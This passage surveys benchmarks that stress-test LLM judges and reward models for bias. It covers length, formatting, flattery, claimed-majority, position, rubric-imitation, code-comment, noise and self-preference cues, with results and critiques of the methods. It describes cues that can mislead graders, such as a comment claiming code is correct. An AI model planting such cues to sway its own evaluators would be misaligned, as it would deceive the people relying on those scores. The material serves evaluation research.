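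Two of the bias tests change the context and leave the answers as they were. The bandwagon test adds a claim to the prompt that most people prefer the worse answer. The "superficial reflection" test puts the better answer first and inserts "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two, so that the worse answer looks like a considered correction.

Position bias has a group to itself. The better answer comes first in the original item and second in the test item.

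The last two biases concern gender and race. The researchers put a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" in front of the better answer and checked whether the judge still preferred that answer. A judge that switched might be biased, or it might mark down any answer that opens with an irrelevant remark. The published results include no neutral opening, such as "I am a teacher", that would distinguish the two explanations.

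A rewrite can accidentally improve the worse answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example from training data they built in a similar way. The user had written "I want to argue with you", and a rewrite meant only to add attractive formatting turned the worse reply into a useful guide to debating. To remove such cases from the benchmark, they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge every pair with a rewritten answer or an identity sentence. They kept only the pairs where the model agreed with the original human label, which left 3,004 of 4,500. Adding the 1,500 context and position pairs, which they did not filter, brings the benchmark to 4,504 items.

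Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the rewritten pairs. The rewrite had added the intended cue in 95% of them, and the better answer was still better in 97%. The weakest results were for flattery, where 81% of pairs contained the cue, and formatting, where the better answer was still better in 88%, but each bias contributed only 12 to 16 pairs.

The filter is itself an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it seems to have removed more than faulty edits. It rejected 203 of the 500 race pairs, although an opening sentence about race leaves the rest of the answer unchanged and so can hardly reverse which answer is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro presumably disagreed with some of the human labels even without the added sentence. Even the strongest judges matched only 73% to 80% of the labels on the unfiltered pairs before any cue was added, so such disagreement would account for perhaps 100 to 135 rejections.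 In some of the other rejected pairs, the sentence may well have swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a test for racial bias should keep those pairs. The benchmark therefore probably understates the bias of judges that resemble its filter.

### The bias sensitivity rate

Zhou and colleagues measure a judge by its bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (verdicts that were right before the edit and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were right before the edit)

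Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 3,777 of the 4,504 items correctly before any cue was added. After the edits, it got 384 of those 3,777 wrong, a rate of 10.2% (95% confidence interval 9.3% to 11.2%). GPT-3.5 had a rate of 35.2%. Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained specifically for grading, had the highest rate, 42.4%. The figures for GPT-3.5 and Prometheus are averages across biases, weighted by the number of items for each bias. Dividing the pooled counts, as for Claude, gives slightly lower rates of 34.9% for GPT-3.5 and 42.0% for Prometheus.

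Counting only verdicts that were right on the original items excludes many judgment errors, but not lucky guesses. A judge that tossed a coin would be right on half of the original items and then wrong on half of those after the edit, for a rate of 50% without any bias. JudgeLM, another small trained judge, was right on only 53.4% of the original items, so its rate of 31.6% must include a good deal of noise. Unlike CALM, JudgeBiasBench has no second run on unedited items to measure this noise. The rate also ignores wrong verdicts that become right.

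Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models resist bias better than models trained for judging. The general models include DeepSeek-R1 at 11.8% and OpenAI's o4-mini at 12.3%, while the four trained judges range from 23.9% to 42.4%. But size could explain much of the difference. The trained judges have only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and two general models of about the same size, Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, had rates of 22.2% and 26.9%, close to the best trained judge's 23.9%.

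### Which cues did the most harm

The table gives the bias sensitivity rate for each cue, in percent. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores one answer at a time, so tests that require seeing both answers do not apply to it.

| Cue | Items | GPT-3.5 | Qwen3 8B | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 291 | 66.0 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 15.5 |
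| Citations | 380 | 28.2 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Formatting | 304 | 41.1 | 22.4 | 13.7 | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| Assertiveness | 351 | 35.3 | 17.7 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Flattery | 295 | 39.7 | 26.9 | 14.8 | 8.1 | 13.7 |
| Emotional tone | 397 | 22.3 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Concrete detail | 362 | 45.5 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| Claimed majority | 500 | 43.6 | 21.7 | 8.8 | 19.5 | – |
| "Wait, let me think" | 500 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 11.9 | – |
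| Position | 500 | 52.8 | 45.8 | 9.1 | 9.6 | – |
| Gender | 327 | 16.3 | 21.7 | 18.9 | 10.3 | 15.2 |
| Race | 297 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 25.5 | 12.7 | 21.1 |

Zhou and colleagues name length, position and formatting as the most persistent biases. Average rates across their 11 prompted and trained judges support this for length (39%) and formatting (34%). Position averages 25%, about the same as a claimed majority and slightly below flattery, assertiveness and concrete detail. Its reputation as one of the most persistent biases comes from a few judges with very high rates.

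The strongest judges also differed. Length was the worst cue for o4-mini, at 30.5%, but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 11.2%. Claude was more sensitive to formatting and to a claimed majority. Their overall rates are only two points apart, so a developer who looked only at those would miss these differences. The length results need some caution because the rewriting model had to shorten the better answer as well as lengthen the worse one, and it is hard to shorten a good answer without losing something useful. The filter rejected more length pairs than pairs of any other kind. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

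### Crossing correct and incorrect answers with styles

JudgeBiasBench always arranges its surface cues to favor the worse answer. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, instead has correct and incorrect answers in several styles and compares them across the style combinations.

Suppose a question has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three increasingly polished styles. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In three the styles match, in three the correct answer is more polished, and in three the incorrect answer is. A judge might be right 75% of the time when the styles match, 95% when the correct answer is more polished, and 45% when the incorrect one is. The 75% measures how well the judge can tell right from wrong when neither answer is more polished. The 50-point gap between the other two figures measures how much it relies on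 polish. Its average across the three groups is about 72%, and a judge that ignored style but knew less might have the same average by scoring 72% in each group.

The crossed design can therefore distinguish weak knowledge from a style bias, but only if scores for the three groups are reported separately. Averaged over all nine comparisons, both of these judges score about 72%. Zhou and colleagues report only an overall RM-Bench score for the judges they trained. When they added examples with misleading cues to a reward model's training data, its bias sensitivity rate fell from 33.3% to 14.4%, while its RM-Bench score rose only from 69.8% to 71.2%. The improvement may not carry over to RM-Bench's styles, or it may be concentrated in the comparisons where polish favours the wrong answer, with small losses elsewhere. The overall score is not enough to tell which.

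### Cues that imitate the rubric or reference answer

Developers often give a judge a rubric or a reference answer to make it more accurate. This material can also bias the judge, because a poor answer may resemble it on the surface. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ComplexEval to measure this bias.

The larger part of ComplexEval has 1,056 preference pairs from 12 kinds of task. A language model wrote a reference answer and a rubric for the pairs, and GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each worse answer to echo one or the other. Judges scored the answers with and without the reference answer or rubric in the prompt. The table gives the judges' accuracy, in percent, for the reference-answer tests.

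| Judge | Original pairs, no reference | Original pairs, with reference | Rewritten pairs, no reference | Rewritten pairs, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 | 70.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 | 74.0 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 64.3 | 59.8 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 | 76.3 | 64.9 | 63.9 |

The reference raised every judge's accuracy on the original pairs but lowered it on the rewritten ones. The same was true of two other judges, Qwen2.5 32B and QwQ 32B. The losses were usually small, and only DeepSeek-R1 lost more than two percentage points. One point is about ten pairs. Rubrics also lowered accuracy on the rewritten pairs for all six judges, by at most 2.2 points.

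DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 69.2% on the original pairs to 59.7% on the rewritten ones even when it saw no reference, so matching answers to the reference cannot explain most of the fall. Copying features from a good reference probably made many of the worse answers more convincing, and perhaps better. The change in the reference's effect is more informative than the total fall. Showing DeepSeek-V3 the reference raised its accuracy by 4.7 points on the original pairs but lowered it by 1.7 points on the rewritten ones.

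The smaller part of ComplexEval has 400 harder items, mostly with references or rubrics written by people. The mathematics items give the clearest evidence. The judge has to find the error in a flawed solution to an Olympiad problem, and the edit makes the solution look more like the official one without correcting the error. Of the errors it had previously found, GPT-4o-mini missed 55% with the edit and 8% without it. DeepSeek-R1 missed 32% and 8%. The creative writing results are harder to interpret because an edit counts as successful if the judge's score rises by at least half a point, and the score should rise if the edit has improved the story.

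Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are especially vulnerable to these cues. Zhou and colleagues find the opposite for most of their cues, although both teams tested DeepSeek-R1. The two results are compatible because a reasoning model can make more use of a reference, helpful or not, and still be the better judge. In ComplexEval, DeepSeek-R1 lost more accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 when shown the reference, but it was still slightly more accurate on the rewritten pairs (59.8% against 58.1%).

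### Pairs in which neither answer is better

Soumik took a different approach with a set of 375 pairs. In most of them the two answers are meant to be equally good, so the right verdict is a tie and any consistent preference is evidence of bias. The score is a difference between two shares:

b = P(judge prefers the answer with the cue) − P(judge prefers the other answer)

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and an unbiased judge scores 0. The answer pairs come from 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. They include 100 style pairs, 50 length pairs, 50 position pairs and 25 pairs with a truncated answer. The other 150 pairs compare answers by different models.

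The style pairs present the same content in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points, and in plain prose. Each pair appears in both orders, so a preference for one position cannot pass for a preference for markdown. Soumik found a stronger bias here than for length or position in every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, whose preference for longer answers was slightly stronger:

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Complete over truncated (share right) |
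|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.96 |

To check whether markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which slot held the markdown. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which supports the claim that the answers were about equally good, though two annotators are very few. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing. Some of its preference on technical questions may be reasonable.

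JudgeBiasBench supports the finding in a different way: formatting was the cue that most often misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet into preferring the worse answer.

For the length pairs, a model expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178. The expansions were not meant to add facts. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the expansion was shorter than the original, but Soumik kept these pairs and treated whichever answer was longer as the long one. Three judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12). With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as ±0.28, so Claude's result could easily be chance, but the difference between Claude and Llama 3.3 70B is large enough to be convincing. The direction also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o moved from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning.

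As a control, Soumik cut full answers of about 485 words to about 182 at a sentence boundary, so the longer answer in each pair really was better. All five judges nearly always chose it. This result is most informative about Claude Sonnet 4, because it rules out a general preference for short answers. It is much less informative about Llama 3.3 70B and the Gemini models, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score.

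### Why two studies disagree about position bias

Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in each of the five judges and called it negligible. In JudgeBiasBench, moving the better answer from first to second place overturned 52.8% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts, 45.8% of Qwen3 8B's and 30.8% of Prometheus's.

The choice of models explains part of the gap. The highest rates in JudgeBiasBench come from old or small judges. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are closer to Soumik's judges in ability, have rates between 7.9% and 9.6%. But Kimi K2, a large model from 2025, has a rate of 25.4%, so large, recent models can also have high rates.

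The items differ even more. In Soumik's position pairs, the two answers are identical and the judge may declare a tie, so position bias has no effect once the judge detects the match. JudgeBiasBench uses different answers, some close in quality, and its position pairs did not go through the filter that removed many debatable labels. Order is more likely to affect the verdict when a judge cannot tell which answer is better.

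Results for the same models on different items support this explanation. GPT-4o had almost no position bias on Soumik's identical answers, but on CALM's preference pairs it changed 22% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, compared with only 7.5% when nothing changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also close to neutral in Soumik's test but clearly favoured one position in Norman and colleagues' tests.

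The metrics also differ. Soumik's score subtracts preferences for the second position from preferences for the first, so a judge swayed toward each position equally often scores 0. The bias sensitivity rate counts every correct verdict that becomes wrong after the swap, including those that changed by chance.

Order still matters in Soumik's results on MT-Bench, which has real answers from different models. Soumik ran each judge in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, ties among 400 pairs rose from 12 in the ordinary single run to 54. If the first of the two runs behaved like that single run, at least 42 verdicts depended on order or noise. The same calculation for all five judges gives about 8% to 18% of pairs, which is at least as high as the rates for the strongest judges in JudgeBiasBench.

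When verdicts had to agree in both orders, the first answer lost 162 wins across the five judges and the second lost 78. The judges therefore seem to have preferred the first position on these pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest imbalance, at 26 of 400 verdicts, or 6.5 percentage points. That is much smaller than GPT-3.5's position bias, but it could still change the order of two closely matched models on a leaderboard.

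## Tests of when a verdict should stay the same and when it should change

Most of the edits described so far are meant to leave the right verdict unchanged. A judge that gave every answer 7 out of 10 without reading it would have a perfect robustness rate, the measure used in CALM. To expose such a judge, a stress set also needs edits that make an answer better or worse and so should change the verdict.

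Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a measure for each requirement:

S = P(verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter)

R = P(verdict changes after an edit that should matter)

Together they give four kinds of judge.

| | Verdict changes when quality changes (high R) | Verdict stays when quality changes (low R) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stays after harmless edits (high S) | Follows quality | Stable but insensitive, such as a judge that gives every answer the same score |
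| Verdict changes after harmless edits (low S) | Reacts to everything, such as a judge that marks down any edited answer | Reacts to the wrong things |

A stability test distinguishes the top row from the bottom row, but not the two judges within the top row. Averaging the two measures is also inadequate, because a judge that never changes its verdict (S = 1, R = 0) and one that always changes it (S = 0, R = 1) both average 0.5.

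### Two ways to fail in FBI

Judges from 2024 came close to both extremes on FBI, a test set from *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to about 500 prompts, then rewrote them to add a particular kind of flaw, such as a spelling mistake, a wrong date or a miscalculation. Students compared each rewrite with the original and accepted it only if it deserved a lower score, which produced 1,884 worse answers. Another 516 rewrites were harmless, either failed attempts to add a flaw or paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

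The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, gave the rewrite the same score as the original. Ideally this would be 100% in the first column and 0% in the others.

| Prompt | Harmless edits | Worse writing | Wrong facts | Ignored instructions | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and score | 71% | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% |
| Explanation and score, with a rubric | 96% | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% |

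With the rubric, the share of real quality drops that GPT-4-Turbo missed rose from 48% to 67%, weighted by the number of items, even though the rubric seemed to clearly improve results on the harmless edits. This may be partly because the rubric used a scale from 1 to 3, on which a small flaw is unlikely to lower the score by a whole point. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly.

Meta's Llama 3 70B failed in the opposite way. When it saw the original answer as a reference, it gave full marks to at most 5% of the worse answers in any category, but also to only 13% of the harmless rewrites. Much of its apparent skill at detecting worse answers therefore came from rarely giving full marks at all.

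### Sensitivity at the same level of stability

A judge can often become more stable by becoming less sensitive, so Chen and colleagues compared judges at similar levels of stability. They asked each judge for a graded score and set the cut-off for turning scores into verdicts so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". Three annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited, decided whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were supposed to change the verdict.

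Only 96 of the 190 supposedly harmless edits passed the same check. The annotators disagreed so often about added padding and elaboration that Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit. Early versions of the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Researchers who lengthen answers to test for length bias can easily add new claims by mistake too.

On average, seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the remaining harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the real changes. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout the least at 9%. The judges changed their verdict 45% of the time when a quantifier was made stronger and 21% of the time when a hedge was deleted. All seven are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest judges of 2026 may do considerably better. Chen and colleagues describe sensitivity as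 untested before their study, but FBI had already tested it. Their main advance is the comparison at matched stability.

### Making worse answers without human labels

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) avoids the cost of human checks by damaging good answers in ways that should always make them worse. It cuts off the end, shuffles sentences, alters numbers, removes names or repeats sentences as padding. The judge compares the original with the damaged version in both orders, and the original is the right choice by construction.

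KC tested a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on 10 reference answers in each of four languages. KC damaged each answer in five ways at two levels of severity and had the model judge each comparison in two orders, which produced 200 verdicts per language.

| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 3 of 40 |
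| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 10 of 40 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 7 of 40 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 7 of 40 |

The judge was clearly weakest in Swahili, where swapping the answers changed its verdict on about half of the pairs. KC combines accuracy, consistency and bias into a reliability score, which was 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. It reports the gap as 23 points, but the gap is 16.4 points, which is a relative drop of 23%.

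Ten reference answers are too few to rank languages that score as closely as English and Hindi. The edits may also work differently across languages, because one finds names partly by their capital letters, which the Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have. Every pair contains a damaged answer, so these tests measure the judge's sensitivity to damage but not how it treats a harmless rewrite.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

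A developer can test both properties with the Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source program from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The program turns an existing benchmark into a set of tests for a particular judge and rubric (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, *Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026).

The harness loads the benchmark's answers and their labels. A language model then rewrites the answers, and a second model can check that each rewrite has the intended label. People can accept, edit or reject the rewrites. The judge then scores the rewritten answers, and the harness reports how often the judge's score matched the expected one.

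Dev and colleagues tried it with four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, and PERSUADE contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows the percentage of scores that were as expected, averaged across the four judges.

| Test | What the harness changes | Expected score | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
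|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Rewrites the answer to break the rubric or reverse its label | Changes | 50.0 | 63.3 | – |
| Layout, three tests | Alters only blank lines, spaces or indentation | Same | 72.5–82.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 35.0–52.5 |
| Paraphrase | Changes the wording and keeps the meaning | Same | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Longer version | Adds explanation and keeps the facts | Same | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
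| Shorter version | Condenses the answer and keeps the facts | Same | 72.5 | – | 47.5 |
| Repeated run | Nothing | Same | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
| Synthetic answers | Writes new answers for each score level | The intended level | – | – | 68.0 |

The harness generates synthetic answers by showing a model examples with the target score and asking for a new answer at that level. A validator scores the result, and if the score misses the target, the harness tries again with more randomness. It also compares the new answers with the originals to avoid near copies.

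The samples are tiny. Dev and colleagues state that they used 10 items per test, so one item changes a single judge's score by 10 percentage points. Some of the HarmBench results, such as 53.3% and 93.3%, are impossible with 10 items but would be possible with 15. The PERSUADE results for synthetic answers are consistent with 31 essays.

On FORTRESS, individual judges recognised between three and seven of the ten label flips. That is a poor result for a safety judge, and testing with paraphrases or layout changes would not have revealed it.

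Dev and colleagues' repeated runs cast doubt on their conclusion that layout changes do more damage than changes in wording. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time when nothing had changed, and 35.0% to 52.5% of the time after a layout change, so there was little if any drop. The HarmBench results offer some support for the conclusion, since the worst layout result is 18 points below the repeated runs, or about three items in 15. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than any layout change.

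Counting only exact matches also makes the essay judges look worse than they were. GPT-4o matched the score on 24 of the 31 synthetic essays, and its average error of 0.23 points implies that it was off by one point on each of the other seven.

### Transcripts of AI agents

A judge that grades an AI agent may have to read a long transcript of messages and tool calls. The harness edits such a transcript to either introduce a violation of the rubric or remove one. One model plans which messages to change, another changes them one at a time, and a third summarises the conversation so that later edits fit the earlier ones.

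Dev and colleagues made 16 transcripts of each kind from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with added violations, mainly because the safety training of GPT-4o, the editing model, interfered with its edits. Only two transcripts in the other group needed corrections.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations (87.5%), while Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, caught 11 (68.75%). On the 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, Opus was right on 15 and Gemini on 12. Both got 26 of 32 right overall, but Opus's errors were mostly missed violations and Gemini's were mostly false alarms. With so few transcripts, these tendencies are only provisional, but they would matter a great deal if they held up, because missed violations and false alarms have very different consequences.

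*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares each faulty transcript with the clean one it came from. A scripted agent first follows the correct procedure at a simulated customer-support desk. A program then adds a single fault, such as skipping an eligibility check before a refund, and replays the run so that the tool results stay consistent. The set contains 300 faulty runs, covering six types of fault, and 100 clean runs.

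| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Faults flagged minus their clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, sees only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% | +16 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B, checks every step | 85.7% | 0% | +83 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checks every step | 99.0% | 100% | −1 point |

The last column uses the 251 faulty runs whose clean originals were also judged. Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost every run, so its 99% detection rate doesn't show that it can tell faulty runs from clean ones.

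Four of the six fault types leave the agent's reply unchanged, so the judge that saw only the request and reply received the same text for the faulty run and the clean one. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It could not have detected them and was objecting to some replies whether or not the run had a fault.

When Mohammadi had the same model check every step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the clean runs. But it caught only nine of 50 invented promises in the final reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription. Eight of those nine had the same wording, an apology that offered a voucher. The added faults are also easier to catch than some real ones. In a later run, the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 added early stops, where the agent quit too soon, but only six of 13 that occurred when a language model ran the desk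 itself.

### Changes to the judge's instructions

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) points out that RAND's harness edits the answers but not the rubric. The judge's instructions also need testing because they are part of the judge.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It ran each instruction twice and measured how much lower a judge's agreement was across the two wordings than across repeated runs of the same wording. Rewording lowered agreement in all four tasks, most when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5.

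Like CALM's robustness rate, the basic score in JudgeSense measures only stability, not correctness. This was deliberate, but an earlier version of the benchmark had a related, unintended flaw. It always put the correct answer first, so it could not distinguish a judge that always chose "A" from a perfect one. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the set.

The rubric's layout also affects scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. On 2,780 responses, this changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3 8B's. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% and 31%, respectively. Most changes were small, and reversing the order moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points.

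### Program code with known correctness

Code is convenient for these tests because a program's correctness doesn't depend on taste. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The 2,000 programs came from real submissions with known results, and the incorrect ones compiled and ran but gave wrong answers.

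Moon and colleagues removed all existing comments, then made six kinds of edit that cannot change what a program does. Four add comments, which a computer ignores. Another replaces variable names with random letters throughout the program, and the last adds a function that the program never uses. Some of the added comments are misleading. A language model wrote these, and the researchers compiled the programs and checked by hand that the code was unchanged.

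The table gives GPT-4o's results for Python.

| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| Comment says "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Comment says an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 60.8% | 72.7% |
| Comment says a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Comment describes the wrong task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
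| Random variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% | 72.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, because a comment that makes GPT-4o more lenient leads it to accept more of both the correct and the incorrect programs. Individual verdicts change much more. GPT-4o accepted 61% of the unedited programs, 71% of those with the "correct code" comment and 39% of those with a misleading description.

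A bias can raise accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B was too strict with unedited Python programs and accepted only 49% of the correct ones. Adding the "correct code" comment raised this to 83% but lowered the share of incorrect programs it rejected from 84% to 58%. Its overall accuracy rose from about 66% to 71%, although the comment contains no evidence about the program.

Asking the judge to write test cases first helped a little. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average shift on incorrect programs fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but accuracy on unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't show how current models respond to the same comments.

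### When most flips go the same way

Direction matters even more when a judge is used to count something. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that decide whether a text relies on a stereotype. Its test set, FABLE, has 3,822 items, made from 42 questions with 91 pairs of names each. In one item, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. The judge decides whether a language model's response favours the first person, the second person or neither.

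Ryu and colleagues then added five kinds of surface noise: typos, informal spelling, colloquial particles such as "lah", missing punctuation, and a combination of typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation. They compared each judge's verdict on the noisy response with its verdict on the clean one. At the level of noise they consider realistic, between 0.7% and 12.3% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the type of noise.

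The table shows the flips under combined noise. The last column is the resulting change in the share of responses that the judge labels as biased.

| Judge | All flips | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | From one person to the other | Change in share called biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3% | 288 | 0 | 183 | +7.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.3% | 178 | 19 | 45 | +4.2 points |
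| Gemma 4 12B | 1.8% | 36 | 22 | 12 | +0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 28 | 38 | 13 | −0.3 points |

Llama's 288 flips between neutral and biased were not evenly split, so they changed the measured amount of bias. An even split would have produced the same total flip rate without changing that amount. Someone using this judge to compare two websites could therefore find more bias on the one with more spelling mistakes, and collecting more text would not correct the error.

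Combined noise is heavier than the word "realistic" suggests. It alters 47% of the words, while Ryu and colleagues cite a study in which about a quarter of the words in real text messages had non-standard spelling. The imbalance is just as clear with typos alone, which alter 27% of the words. Llama changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and 2 from biased to neutral. The corresponding counts were 112 and 20 for Qwen3, and 30 and 24 for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four judges. GPT-5.4's difference could easily be chance.

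Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole text to call it neutral, while a single surviving fragment can be enough to make it choose a side. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that Llama may have fallen back on a default answer when the text became hard to read. Of its 288 new "biased" verdicts, 258 chose the second person, whom it had already chosen twice as often as the first on clean text.

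Nobody checked by hand that the noisy responses kept their meaning, although the rules never add, remove or reorder content words. Ryu and colleagues also did not check whether the original verdicts were correct, or whether the person chosen was the one the stereotype would target. Because FABLE contains no edits that make a neutral response biased, or the reverse, a judge that called every response neutral would pass with no flips.

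## Tests of whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. Researchers can test for other biases with controlled edits, such as adding a citation to an answer and leaving the rest alone. They can't test for self-preference directly this way, because changing an answer's author means replacing its text, and the new text may be better or worse.

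The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answers over a rival's. This win rate doesn't separate bias from ability. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and then each judges its own answers against those of the same rival.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer is better | 80 | 40 |
| Picks its own answer when it is better | 76 of 80 | 35 of 40 |
| Picks its own answer when it is worse | 4 of 20 | 20 of 60 |
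| Picks its own answer, total | 80 | 55 |

Model A picks its own answers more often than Model B does, but no more often than their quality justifies. Model B picks its own answers in 15 more cases than their quality justifies. Those 15 cases may not be self-preference, because a poor judge might choose other models' bad answers just as readily.

Answer quality can also be mistaken for self-preference in current models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from American doctors and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, while the figure for Qwen 3.8 27B was 18.8%. But the panel as a whole also ranked Opus's answers first and Qwen's last, so these win rates mostly reflect the quality of the answers.

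### Subtracting a gold judgment

One remedy is to subtract the win rate that the answers deserve. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call the result the DBG score, for the difference between a biased judge and a gold judge:

DBG = w_judge − w_gold

Here w_judge is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer, and w_gold is the share in which that answer wins under the gold judgment. Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 15 percentage points. The gold judgment in the study was a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The judges came from other model families and compared each pair of answers in both orders, using 500 questions from each of three datasets.

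The subtraction changes the result for Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of pairs, but the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen if anything underrated its own answers. A comparison with Llama's judgments alone, which favoured Qwen's answers in 50.0% of pairs, would have suggested slight self-preference.

The DBG score depends on the accuracy of its gold judgments. The gold judges agreed with human labels on 74 of 100 pairs. The two win rates for the stronger model were closer, at 66% and 63%, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. But a three-point error is as large as the DBG scores of several of the bigger models, so scores that small are weak evidence of self-preference.

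DBG scores from different pairings are also hard to compare, because the same bias looks smaller when one answer is much better than the other. Chen and colleagues model the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality gap between the answers, b is the bias, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A bias of b = 0.5 adds 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0) but less than 2 points when the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 3).

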